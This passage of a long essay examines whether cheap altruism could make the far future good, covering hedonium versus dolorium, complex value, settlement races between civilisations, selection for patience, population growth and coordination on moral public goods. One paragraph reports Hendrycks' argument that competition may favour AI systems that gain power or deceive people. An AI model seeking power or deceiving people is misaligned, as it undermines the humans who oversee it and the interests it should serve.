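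The units could instead be explicitly moral, so that a pain and a pleasure are equal when we would be indifferent between causing both and causing neither. Such units would be useful for making decisions, but people who agreed on every fact about the hardware could still disagree about H and D. Someone who cares ten times as much about a pain as about an otherwise similar pleasure would count ten times as many units in the pain. For them, D would be ten times H even if dolorium were an exact mirror image of hedonium.

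This is why Knutsson objects to another of Shulman's suggestions, that we distinguish ordinary utilitarians from people who give extra weight to suffering by asking how much hedonium they would want in return for some dolorium. Suppose two people each demand ten joules' worth of hedonium for one joule's worth of dolorium. One may think that pain matters ten times as much as pleasure, and the other that a joule can produce ten times as much pain as pleasure. They give the same answer, although they disagree about how much pain matters and how much of it a joule can produce.

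Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, rejects that kind of symmetry. If Moen is right, H and D can be meaningfully compared, but they could still differ.

Even if people agreed on units for pleasure and pain, H and D would measure how much of each a unit of energy can produce, not how intense the experiences are. The most efficient hedonium might consist of a vast number of faint pleasures. The most efficient dolorium might consist of faint pains or of a few minds in agony. People who think extreme suffering is especially important would consider the agony much worse, even if the total amount of suffering were the same.

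H and D also leave out the resources needed to make the hardware and its software, and Knutsson notes that dolorium might take less to make or be easier to make. A one-off difference in the resources used for design would matter little on a cosmic scale. If designing hedonium used up a whole star and designing dolorium used nothing, an altruist with 100,000 stars to give would lose 0.001% of them. A difference in the resources needed to make each copy would matter much more, because it would apply to every star.

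### Whether any pleasure could match the worst pain

Some people deny that hedonium could produce anything better than a neutral state. Vinding suggests that cravings and needs may be what moves us, and that what we call pleasure may be relief from them. On that view, no state is better than being perfectly content and undisturbed. The Epicureans similarly held that the complete absence of pain was the limit of pleasure.

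People willingly suffer for love, money and good food, but these choices alone can't settle whether pleasure is a real positive. Someone who climbs a painful mountain for the joy of the summit could also be trying to satisfy a longing that would otherwise bother them. Introspection doesn't settle the question either. Vinding cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports many states of unusually intense bliss and still concludes that pleasure as a positive doesn't exist, while plenty of people who have felt much milder joys would disagree.

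If this view is right, altruists can't use their 1% of resources to create 1,000 units of welfare, or any positive amount. They can only prevent the 99 units of suffering that other people cause. Preventing 50 would bring the total to −49, and preventing all 99 would bring it to zero. Altruism would still be worthwhile, but it couldn't make the future better than an empty one.

A less radical view is that great pleasures exist, and may be as intense as the worst pains, but can't compensate for them. Tomasik imagines a button that creates one person in torment and two in equally intense bliss. He wouldn't press it, and guesses that at least half of people would agree. His main reason is that someone in extreme agony would give up any future pleasure to make the agony stop, so from their point of view nothing makes up for it. He recognises that someone in extreme bliss might accept any future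 suffering to make the bliss continue. He sees no impartial way to settle the conflict, but sides with the person in agony.

Shulman's evolutionary argument gives some reason to distrust this reaction, because people who imagine the button have probably felt severe pain but nothing like the bliss on offer. Vinding replies that most people are also far from having felt the worst possible pain. He adds that evolution may also have biased us in the other direction, by giving us a strong attachment to existence that makes us reluctant to admit that suffering could outweigh the good in life. Both biases are hard to measure, and even if we could correct for them and found that H = D, we would still have to decide whether creating happiness is as important as preventing suffering.

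### If value is complex and suffering is simple

Good could also take more resources to produce than harm because it requires more than pleasure. Many people think a good life needs several things together, such as happiness, knowledge, freedom and real relationships, and that a life with only one of them is worth much less. Loneliness or humiliation can make suffering worse, but suffering doesn't seem to need anything else to be terrible. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compared a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure with one containing only intense physical pain. He thought the first might be good but surely not very good, while the second would be very bad.

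If that's right, a good world is harder to design than a bad one. *No easy eutopia* includes a simple model in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, each with a random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Even a future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, because one or two low factors make the whole product low.

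If the altruists who could get 1,000 units of welfare from their 1% did no better than chance on five factors, they would get about 31 on average, and the total would be −68 instead of 901. Someone who wanted to create suffering and needed to get only one factor right would produce 500 units on average by doing no better than chance, so a unit of resources would produce 16 times as much harm as good.

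Altruists would presumably do better than chance, because they would try to get every factor right. With 0.9 on each they would get 590 units, and the future would be good by a wide margin. They would break even at about 0.63 on each. So cheap altruism can still be worthwhile if value is complex, but only if altruists know roughly what a good life involves and provide nearly all of it. Complexity may also make each good life require more resources. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and many people say they would refuse to plug in because they want real friends and real achievements. A simulation that met their standards would have to contain other minds and a world worth exploring, which would probably take much more computation than bliss alone.

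The argument doesn't apply for someone who thinks that only conscious experience matters. For them, hedonium provides everything of value, and good is as simple as harm. But they might still be disappointed by what altruists fund. Suppose that rich lives full of art, friendship and discovery take 100 times as many resources as an equal amount of happiness in the form of hedonium. Altruists who funded such lives would get ten units of happiness from their 1%, and subtracting the 99 units of suffering would leave a total of −89. If value is complex and altruists fund hedonium instead, they may produce almost nothing of value. Altruists therefore need the right theory of wellbeing as well as good intentions, unless an intermediate view is correct. If happiness alone has a tenth of the value of a rich and happy life, for instance, the hedonium would be worth 100 units, just enough to outweigh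 the suffering.

Variety could also matter. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes that an experience adds less value the more similar experiences already exist. On this view, if an altruist filled a galaxy with identical blissful minds, each extra star would soon add very little value. The altruist would do more good by creating many different kinds of good life.

It's less clear what a view like this should imply about dolorium. If repeated suffering also counted for less and less, a billion more copies of the same agony would make the world hardly any worse, which few people would accept. If each copy counted in full, a sadist could do as much harm with each extra star as with the last, while an altruist would need new kinds of happiness to keep doing as much good. *The Saturation View* concedes that its implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept.

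## Whether competition and population growth would leave a surplus

An altruist can't use a star's resources to support happy minds if all of those resources go to defending the star from rivals. A company that gave away half its profits today would risk losing customers to a competitor that reinvested everything. If the owners of galaxies face similar pressure, generous ones may lose their galaxies before they can do much good. Population growth could also eliminate the surplus, even without conflict, if the number of people rose until each had barely enough to live on.

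### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

In 2012, Shulman described a race between two neighbouring civilisations that begin settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible, and what they build contains far less welfare, or more suffering than happiness. If the Locusts are even slightly faster, it seems they will reach nearly every star first.

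Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast as the Locusts, because they can do the same things until there is nothing left to claim, and only then start creating welfare. Both would send out self-replicating probes, which land at a star, build more probes from local material and launch them towards other stars. Every probe needs an AI system, star maps and a large library of engineering knowledge. An instruction to create welfare later, or to obey orders that arrive later, might add a billionth to this data. Most of a probe's mass is engines, fuel, shielding and factory equipment rather than data, so Shulman suggests that the instruction might slow a probe by about a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would make far more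 difference.

In an endless universe, a speed advantage of even a trillionth would eventually decide the race. If the two civilisations started ten light-years apart, the Locusts would gain ten light-years on the Eudaimonians after travelling ten trillion, and could then surround them and take everything beyond. But the expansion of space puts galaxies more than some billions of light-years away out of reach, so the race would end at roughly a thousandth of the distance the Locusts would need. If each side got half of the accessible resources, the future could still be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had got everything.

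This strategy requires the Eudaimonians to put off all their giving until the end. Suppose that some settlers instead give away a millionth of their resources at every stop, and that their numbers shrink by a millionth per generation relative to rivals who give nothing. If stops are a million light-years apart, a journey of ten billion light-years takes 10,000 generations, and the givers' relative numbers fall by only 1%. If stops are a thousand light-years apart, the journey takes ten million generations, and their relative numbers fall by more than 99.99%.

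### Burning the cosmic commons

Shulman was responding to an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a wave of settlers in which whoever reaches a star first keeps it. Settlers differ in their strategies, and after long enough only the fastest remain at the front. If colonies at the front regularly founded more than one new colony each, some could accept fewer successful offspring in return for slightly more speed, and their descendants would pull ahead. This continues until, on average, only one of all the probes a colony launches founds another colony, leaving no extra offspring to give up for more speed.

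A colony in this position would use almost any amount of resources to build better probes. Suppose it launches a trillion probes and expects one to survive, and that the risk of destruction is the same for each light-year travelled. Halving that risk would raise a probe's chance of survival from one in a trillion to one in a million. The colony would therefore accept a million tougher probes instead of a trillion ordinary ones, even if each took a million times the resources to build. It would have no surplus left for altruism, however rich in resources its star was.

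Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. If settlers who fell behind kept their ancestors' preferences, they would hurry after the front instead of staying to build lasting civilisations.

Shulman answers that burning resources for speed is worth less and less as the universe fills up. Early in the race, a slightly faster probe might secure many galaxies for its descendants, so the Eudaimonians would burn resources too. Near the end, few galaxies would be left unclaimed, so the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the resources of the last ones they reached.

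Those last galaxies would also be numerous, because volume grows with the cube of distance. If galaxies are spread evenly and the settlers burn every one within 90% of the maximum distance, 27% of them would remain. The waste would be enormous, but if ten billion people shared the remaining galaxies, each would get about half of one.

A decade after his first paper, Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, also concluded that the wave might leave a good deal behind. Competition at the front selects only weakly against colonies that leave a few settlers behind for good. Those settlers could redevelop their own star and then the empty ones nearby. They could also hold on to them, because he assumes that invading even a moderately developed star costs far more than the invader could gain. (He gives his whole set of assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least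 5% of our descendants.)

Most of the settled universe might escape the competitive pressure at the frontier of settlement. But Hanson expects the aims of those who stay behind to be somewhat arbitrary, because the race to settle new territory would have neither selected for those aims nor removed them. Those who stay behind would have a surplus and might use it for anything.

In the comments on Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that a civilisation with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources. It would have to compete as hard as everyone else and then wait, which he thought would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

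Another commenter doubted that the plan would survive so many generations of copying. If some probes lost the instruction to create welfare and did better without it, their descendants might take over. Shulman had already argued in his post that computers can compare spare copies of their data and correct errors, which would make important mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things. The commenter also worried that settlers might need all their resources for defence. Shulman thought that the distances between stars would limit this problem, and that threatened owners could at least use their resources quickly. They would get less computation that way, because computers could do more with the same energy if they waited trillions of years for the universe to cool.

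Finally, the commenter questioned whether anyone would pay for probes with such an instruction. Launching the first ones would take a huge effort, and Shulman expected people to be more willing to support it if the probes would eventually create something they valued. The commenter replied that sponsors might prefer private paradises for simulations of themselves, some of which could contain suffering, but by the end of the exchange conceded having been somewhat too pessimistic.

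### Rivals who want to burn everything

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of race. In the first, all the competitors burn resources but would prefer that everyone burned less. They could all gain from an agreement to slow down, and better technology might help them reach and enforce one. In the second, some competitors want to burn resources for the sake of it, so nobody can offer them a better deal.

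If these locust-like competitors burned whole galaxies to travel 1% faster, a civilisation that refused to do the same would lose a ten-light-year head start within about a thousand light-years. Shulman's figure of one trillionth covers the resources needed to carry an instruction, but a civilisation that wants to preserve galaxies could also lose much more by falling behind. It could keep up by burning galaxies too, but it would destroy what it hoped to use, while its competitors would lose nothing they cared about.

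Altruists would also have less left over if attack were easier than defence, because they would have to match the resources locusts put into weapons. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defenders would have the advantage in space. A commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that they would, and so estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. This estimate is reasonable if the future would keep all its value when defenders have the advantage and lose all of it when attackers do. But strong defences protect whoever arrives first, including locusts, so altruists could lose a great deal to faster rivals without ever being attacked.

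Altruists may also not want to copy some winning strategies, such as Carlsmith's example of one that involves a lot of suffering or exploitation. If the fastest probes or most productive workers suffered, altruists would have to fall behind or cause some of the harm they hoped to prevent. Shulman doubts that the probes would add much to the total, because machines made mostly of engines, fuel and shielding have little room for computation.

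### Selection for patience

Christiano argues that competition doesn't have to favour selfishness, though many people expect it to, even before anyone leaves Earth. His reason is that nearly everyone who cares about the far future has the same reasons to survive and gather resources. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself will both build up their power first. If the first person started by making people happy, the rival would take over.

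He thinks selfishness has done better in the past partly because animals don't plan far ahead. An animal that wants food and offspring will multiply without understanding why, while one that wants to help others will usually help straight away and have less left for its own descendants. Reproduction also passes on values very unreliably. Parents can't give their children exact copies of their aims, and a charitable foundation has to hire new staff who bring their own. If machines could plan well and pass on their values intact, altruism would lose both disadvantages.

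Competition would then favour patience. Suppose two people with equal fortunes earn 5% a year. One spends 3% of her fortune each year and the other spends 1%, so their fortunes grow by 2% and 4%. After 500 years the second is more than 16,000 times as rich. Christiano predicts that concern for one's own near future will therefore lose influence to concern for what society is like over very long periods.

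Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that patient altruists might survive but doubts that they would take over, because an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason as any altruist to care about what happens millions of years from now. Rich people and companies already invest strategically, including in technologies that could bring great power later. He also thinks competition could remove much of today's altruism, since people who help others on impulse may not be strategic about it. Without more evidence, he would expect the long-term balance between egoists and altruists to roughly resemble the balance among powerful people now.

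In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks is more pessimistic. He argues that competition will push companies and armed forces to hand over more and more work to AI systems, and to keep and copy the most successful ones. Systems that gain power, or deceive people when it helps, could then spread at the expense of those that put human interests first. In nature, altruism mostly benefits relatives or partners who can return the favour, and people might be neither to AI systems.

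Hendrycks and Christiano disagree less than it may seem, because Hendrycks mainly describes how successful agents behave, while Christiano describes what they ultimately want. A patient altruist might behave just like an egoist for millions of years. But Christiano's argument applies only to agents who plan well and keep their aims. If companies keep changing their AI systems to improve short-term results, competition could change what the systems want as well as what they do.

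### When fanatics are patient too

Crawford tests the argument with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how the shares of different groups change. If a group has share x and growth rate f, and F is the average growth rate of the whole population, weighted by each group's share, then

dx/dt = x(f − F).

A group's share rises when it grows faster than average and falls when it grows more slowly. The ratio of two groups' sizes changes exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rates.

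First suppose the population contains only altruists and people who care only about the near term, and the altruists start at 1%. If the altruists' rate is 1.5 and the others' is 1, the altruists reach 10% in about five steps and 60% in ten, as Crawford says. (A step could be a year or a decade.) Crawford also says that altruists with a rate of 1.1 would go from 1% to 5% in seven steps, but this doesn't follow from the equation. Their ratio to the others has to rise from 1/99 to 5/95, or about 5.2 times, which takes 16.5 steps when the rates differ by 0.1. After seven steps they would be only 2% of the population. They would still dominate eventually, but they would take more than twice as long to reach 5% as Crawford says.

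Adding the fanatics from the earlier example, whose aims might include punishing their enemies, gives these shares:

| Step | Altruists (rate 1.5) | Fanatics (rate 1.8) | Everyone else (rate 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |
| 21 | 0.9% | 99% | Almost none |

The fanatics overtake the altruists soon after step 5, when each group has about 11%. The altruists' share keeps growing for another three steps because both groups are still gaining on everyone else, but by step 21 it is slightly below where it started.

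In another version of the model, no fanatical group stays ahead for long. The altruists start with 5% of the population and keep a growth rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% each. The fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2 for one step, and grow at 0.8 the rest of the time. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but each one's average rate is only 0.92, so after ten steps the altruists have about 95% of the population. Occasional bursts of fanaticism therefore don't necessarily win, provided the fanatics can't use a burst to seize permanent control.

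Altruists might cooperate better and have more accurate beliefs, but Crawford thinks they may also hesitate more because they worry about irreversible mistakes. Fanatics could seize power without many followers. People with short-term aims can also have lasting effects, for instance by shaping institutions to suit themselves. Nobody knows the growth rates well enough to say which group would win.

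The cheap altruism argument doesn't require the altruists to win, however. Even 0.9% of the accessible resources could provide vast benefits if competition stopped at step 21 and the altruists could keep their share. If competition continued, their share would fall by about a quarter with each further step.

### When population absorbs the abundance

If settlers expand in every direction at a constant speed, their territory grows as the cube of time. A million years after they set out, their territory takes another 260,000 years to double. If the population doubles faster than that, each person's share shrinks.

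Copying could make such growth easy. If computers can run minds, adding another mind requires more hardware but no pregnancy or childhood. After 50 doublings, ten billion minds would become 10²⁵, and the Sun's output would provide just 40 watts for each. At one doubling a year, the Sun's entire output would be in use within a lifetime.

Over the last two centuries, incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, the researcher explains why this might not last. The laws of nature probably limit how efficiently anyone can grow food or run a computation. As technology approaches that limit, economic growth should slow. If population growth doesn't slow too, people could eventually return to subsistence.

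Most people would presumably rather stay rich, but a few enthusiasts could change the outcome. If one person in ten billion made copies that doubled in number every year, and nobody else had copies or children, the copies would be half the population after about 33 years. People sometimes make a similar argument about religious groups with large families, though Assadi considers that argument unsettled. Unlike children, who often leave their parents' way of life, copies would start out wanting exactly what the original wanted.

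Copying makes other people poorer only if they have to share their resources with the copies. Suppose each owner has two galaxies and must support any copies they make from their own resources. One owner could fill both galaxies with poor copies while the neighbours kept everything they had. If every new mind were instead entitled to an equal share of all resources, the neighbours' surplus would shrink. Societies could prevent this by limiting the number of copies, or by requiring anyone who creates a mind to give it enough to live well, but they would need a way to enforce these rules.

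Even if the neighbours still had a surplus, their gifts would do less good. If one of them gave a millionth of their two galaxies to the enthusiast's copies, who already fill two galaxies, each copy's resources would increase by only a millionth. A small gift can create many new happy lives, but it can't do much for a population that large.

A crowded future could still be good if life at subsistence were worth living. Hanson thinks settlers at the frontier could find value and happiness in their hard lives, though he assumes they would have few luxuries. In that case the future's value would come from a vast number of modest lives, whether or not anyone had a surplus to give away.

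### What could stop the pressure

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is a likely example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers became numerous enough to take the land. An evolutionary future could be good, but only by luck.

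He considers three ways of avoiding one. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but have bad results. Countries or other groups could coordinate without a government above them, as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did in the 1970s. They drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and enforced the rules themselves. Finally, defence could become so much easier than attack that people could ignore their competitors. Some hunter-gatherers were safe from farmers in this way until ships could reach their islands.

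If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Assadi doesn't propose any numbers. If each probability is 50%, the result is 12.5%. Three equal probabilities would each have to be about 22% to bring the result down to 1%, so we would need to be nearly 80% confident in each safeguard, even assuming that the earlier ones had failed. This is only a minimum, because a world government might choose not to restrain competition, or might not last. One that collapsed after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time available.

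A world government could also become a permanent tyranny, so Assadi thinks promoting coordination may be safer. Carlsmith, who faces the same dilemma over locusts, believes the best futures would require considerable limits on competition but fears that whoever enforced those limits could bring oppression or stagnation.

Those limits would have to be in place before the frontier gets too far away. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped ships after anyone who breaks the rules. Once its growth slows, Hanson argues, enough settlers with varied enough aims could get so far ahead that no threat or reward from home would affect them.

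## Whether many people who each care a little can act together

The limits on competition that Carlsmith favours would help everyone who wants a good future, including people who did nothing to enforce them. If many galaxy owners want strangers to be happy, gifts to strangers are a moral public good too. An owner who cares too little to give anything on their own might still want to join an agreement under which everyone gives.

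### From charity to taxes

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he benefited equally from its relief whoever paid for it. People in this position might be willing to help the poor only if everyone else did. Neighbours in a small community can put pressure on anyone who doesn't contribute, but Friedman thought this was much harder in large, impersonal communities. He therefore accepted that the state should do something about poverty, though he regretted the compulsion.

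Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, made the idea more precise. Suppose Mutt earns $10,000 a year and Jeff earns $3,000. If Mutt would be happier with Jeff better off, a transfer from Mutt to Jeff can benefit both. Mutt would probably make the transfer voluntarily if they were the only two people, but if there are many people like Mutt, each may wait for the others to give. A tax could then benefit the people who pay it as well as those who receive the money.

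The term "moral public good" comes from *Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020), which describes an imaginary kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and everyone's welfare is the logarithm of their income. A coin therefore adds 10,000 times as much to a peasant's welfare as to a noble's. But each noble cares as much about the combined welfare of all the peasants as about their own, so they care only a millionth as much about any one peasant as about themselves. Giving away a coin is then worth only a hundredth as much to a noble as keeping it, so no noble gives.

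However, if a tax takes one coin from every noble, the peasants gain a thousand coins. Each noble values that gain ten times as much as the coin they lose. The nobles would want to raise the tax to 45% of their income, at which point the peasants' total income would equal what the nobles have left. Each peasant would then have 5.5 times as much as before.

### A million galaxy owners

In their essay for Forethought, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor apply this reasoning to the far future. They imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. The owners can fill their galaxies with blissful copies of themselves, or use them for something they all value, such as a civilisation of flourishing strangers. Each owner values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy devoted to the shared good, and doesn't care about anyone else's copies. Both preferences are linear.

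Suppose each of a million owners values a galaxy filled with their own copies at 1 and a galaxy devoted to the shared good at 0.001. An owner who acts alone would give up 1 to gain 0.001, so nobody gives. If they all devote their galaxies to the shared good, each gets a million times 0.001, or 1,000. Every owner is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, without having become any kinder.

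N people who each have utility x + kg, with k below 1, would give nothing alone. If they can make a binding agreement, they will all give everything as long as Nk is above 1. When k is 0.001, just over a thousand people would be enough. Caring more wouldn't increase their gifts, because they would already be giving all they had.

Other kinds of bargain between people with linear preferences usually achieve much less. Suppose one owner cares only about pleasure and another only about freedom. Each could adjust their galaxy to suit the other, but even if both galaxies became almost perfect by both standards, each owner would only go from one good galaxy to two. For a hundred owners to gain a hundredfold this way, they would need a use of galaxies that was nearly ideal by a hundred different standards, and there probably isn't one.

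### Three ways to divide $100 trillion

Forethought's second example is a much closer case. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and each has the same utility function as the ruler with $100 trillion in the earlier case: √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g. Here x is spending on basics, y is spending on copies of oneself, and g is now everyone's combined spending on the shared good.

The next dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls as x rises. The next dollar spent on copies always adds 0.025, and the next dollar spent on the shared good always adds 5 × 10⁻¹², one five-billionth as much.

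A single ruler, as before, spends $400 on basics, the point at which 1/(2√x) falls to 0.025, and everything else on copies.

If people share the wealth equally, each has $10,000. Without coordination, each person reasons as the ruler did and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies. Together they spend $4 trillion on basics, $96 trillion on copies, and again nothing on the shared good.

Now suppose they can agree that everyone will give the same amount. For each dollar a person gives, the shared good then receives ten billion dollars, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person's utility. This is twice what a dollar spent on copies adds, so nobody buys copies. A dollar spent on basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.05 at x = 100, so each person spends $100 on basics and gives the other $9,900.

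| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's utility from 20 + 240 = 260 to 10 + 495 = 505, so they would all vote to give up 99% of their wealth.

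But the group has to be very large. With only four billion people, each dollar given would add 0.02, less than a dollar spent on copies, so they would fund none of the shared good even if they coordinated perfectly. The number of people who have to share power therefore depends on how strongly they prefer their private projects. Forethought finds it quite plausible that people will value those projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared good, and somewhat plausible that they will value them a few billion times as much.

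### When a single ruler does better

In both examples, dividing wealth among many people helps if they can coordinate and makes no difference if they can't. If people want only so much for themselves, dividing wealth among them can make things worse.

With the same utility function, √x + kg, and k = 10⁻¹², a single owner of a galaxy of 10³⁰ units would keep only 25,000 stars. If ten billion people shared the galaxy equally, each would have ten stars, and none would give anything on their own, because nobody with these preferences gives until they have 25,000. If they agreed to give equal amounts, each unit a person gave would result in ten billion units given in total. Each person would then keep only 2,500 units, and together they would keep less than a hundred-thousandth of one star.

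The same order holds for any utility function of the form xᵃ + kgᵇ, with a and b between 0 and 1. Dividing the wealth among N people leaves each with less for private wants, which makes the next unit of private spending N¹⁻ᵃ times as valuable. Coordination makes the next unit of giving N times as valuable. Coordinated owners give more than a ruler because N is greater than N¹⁻ᵃ, and uncoordinated owners give less than a ruler because only their private spending becomes more valuable.

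A ruler can give more than even coordinated owners if people want nothing more for themselves beyond some point. Suppose there are 10,000 units of wealth and each person's utility is min(1, x) + kg, where x is what they keep and g is the total given, so each wants exactly one unit for themselves. A ruler keeps one unit and gives 9,999. If a thousand people share the wealth and k is 1/2,000, a coordinated gift of one unit from each adds only 0.5 to each person's utility, while the first unit they keep adds 1. They each keep one unit and give 9,000 in total. (If k were 1/500, the coordinated gift would add 2, and they would give all 10,000.) The ruler's advantage matters less as wealth grows, because the thousand people would still keep only a thousand units out of a trillion.

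If everyone gives a fixed share of what they have, the total given doesn't depend on whether they coordinate or how wealth is distributed. Ten billion people who each give a millionth of their wealth give a millionth of the total, as would a single ruler who owned everything and gave the same share. Promising people that others will match their gifts doesn't change the share they give.

Coordination matters again if people have a similar utility function but care about the total that everyone gives. Suppose each person has utility (1 − a) ln x + a ln g, where g is everyone's combined giving and a is a millionth. If ten billion people coordinate, they each give a millionth of their wealth. If they don't, they each give only about a ten-billionth of that, because each treats the others' gifts as a substitute for their own.

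Donors seem to care about their own gifts as well as the total given. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that if people cared only about the total, the fraction who gave would shrink towards zero as the economy grew. But Andreoni cited surveys in which more than 85% of households gave to charity, as Chung (2025) notes. Christiano thinks many people give to the poor in the way they chip in for a local park, because they want to do their part in something they would like to exist. If people in the far future are similar, they will give something even without an agreement, but an agreement may not persuade them to give much more.

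Forethought favours spreading power widely, provided people can coordinate. For every type of preference it checked, uncoordinated owners funded no more of the shared good than a single ruler with the same preferences would have. But a real ruler might care much less about others than most people do, or not at all, and nobody else would have resources to give.

### Why people might not sign

In the first example, an owner who keeps their galaxy while everyone else gives gets 1 from copies and 999.999 from the shared good. The total of 1,000.999 is slightly more than the 1,000 they would get by giving too. In the second, someone who keeps all their money while everyone else gives has a utility of 755 instead of 505. Superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break, as Forethought suggests in *Convergence and Compromise*, but it wouldn't give people a reason to sign them.

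One solution is an assurance contract, which binds the signers only if enough people sign. If it requires everyone to sign, nobody can gain by refusing, because a single refusal cancels the deal, but so does a single mistake. If each of the million galaxy owners were 99.999% likely to sign, the chance that all of them would sign would be about one in 22,000.

A contract that needs only 90% of people can take effect even if some refuse, but then people will sign only if they think their signature might be decisive. Forethought models a thousand people who value the shared good 1% as much as their own copies. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1 and everyone gets shared goods they value at $9. If exactly 899 others sign, one more person gains a net $8 by signing. If 900 or more others sign, an additional signer wastes a dollar. People are indifferent between signing and refusing when they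 think the second case is eight times as likely as the first. This happens when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract then succeeds only about a third of the time. In another equilibrium, nobody signs, because one signature would achieve nothing.

By the same formula, a 90% contract among the million galaxy owners would succeed about 81% of the time, and each signer would then get back 900 times what they gave up. With 100 million people who valued the shared good a hundred-thousandth as much as their copies, the return would be the same, but the contract would succeed only about 0.1% of the time, because each signature would be much less likely to be decisive. (Forethought gives 0.001% for this case, which seems to be a probability of 0.001 written as a percentage.) Success would be practically impossible for the ten billion people in the second example, because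 each would sign with a probability of about 80% and the contract needs 90% of them.

Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, study an organisation that asks for volunteers and, if it gets enough, picks at random exactly as many as it needs. Everyone it picks knows that the project will fail without them, but people can still avoid being picked by not volunteering. This can work well for groups of thousands. But as a group grows without limit, the chance of success falls to zero if the number of helpers needed grows faster than the two-thirds power of the group's size. This happens when the project needs a fixed share of the group, such as 90%. Battaglini and Palfrey conclude that very large societies need governments with the power to compel people to contribute.

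Forethought's contracts, by contrast, become more likely to succeed as more people join, if the strength of their concern stays the same, because twice as many galaxy owners can create twice as much of the shared good. Battaglini and Palfrey instead assume a project that is worth the same to each member however large the group is. Larger groups may therefore find it easier to fund flourishing civilisations across many galaxies, but harder to fund a single project such as preserving one planet.

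Other ways of designing a voluntary agreement have similar problems. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, study arrangements that charge people according to how much they value the good. In one example, two people have 3 and 4 units of wealth, and their utilities are x + 2 ln y and x + 3 ln y, where x is the wealth a person keeps and y is the amount of the public good. If both take part, each keeps one unit and they fund five. If the first person stays out, the second still funds three units, and the first person's utility rises from 4.2 to 5.2. The second person could also gain by staying out while the first took part. Saijo and Yamato prove that no arrangement of this kind always gives everyone a reason to join. In the economies they study, the cases where everyone has a reason to join disappear as the group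 grows.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, model a game in which people decide whether to take part before bargaining begins. They find that an efficient outcome is possible but that even very small transaction costs can prevent it. When Hong and Lim (2016) ran this game in a laboratory, people fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly in larger groups. This is mildly encouraging, but the groups were far smaller than ten billion people.

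If future technology lets people alter their own preferences, it could also give them a new way to avoid contributing to the shared good. Suppose people know that someone will soon design a contract for everyone who values that good. Each person then has a reason to stop caring about it beforehand, because the designer would leave out anyone who would refuse to contribute, and that person would still benefit, by their original standards, from what the others provided. But if everyone did this, nobody would be left to contribute. The designer could remove the advantage of changing by promising in advance to include anyone who had ever cared, but people might alter their preferences before the designer could make the promise. Forethought suspects that this problem may have no solution, though it has spent less time on agreements with several rounds, in which people can see who has already contributed.

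### Making everyone pay

Taxes avoid most of these problems, because people can't keep their money by refusing to sign. Someone who votes for a tax is also voting for everyone else to pay it, so they needn't worry that others will take advantage of them. In Christiano's kingdom, all thousand nobles would vote for the tax, though none would donate on their own. This example counters the argument, made by some libertarians including Friedman's son David, that if most people want to feed the hungry, someone kind will do it without the state.

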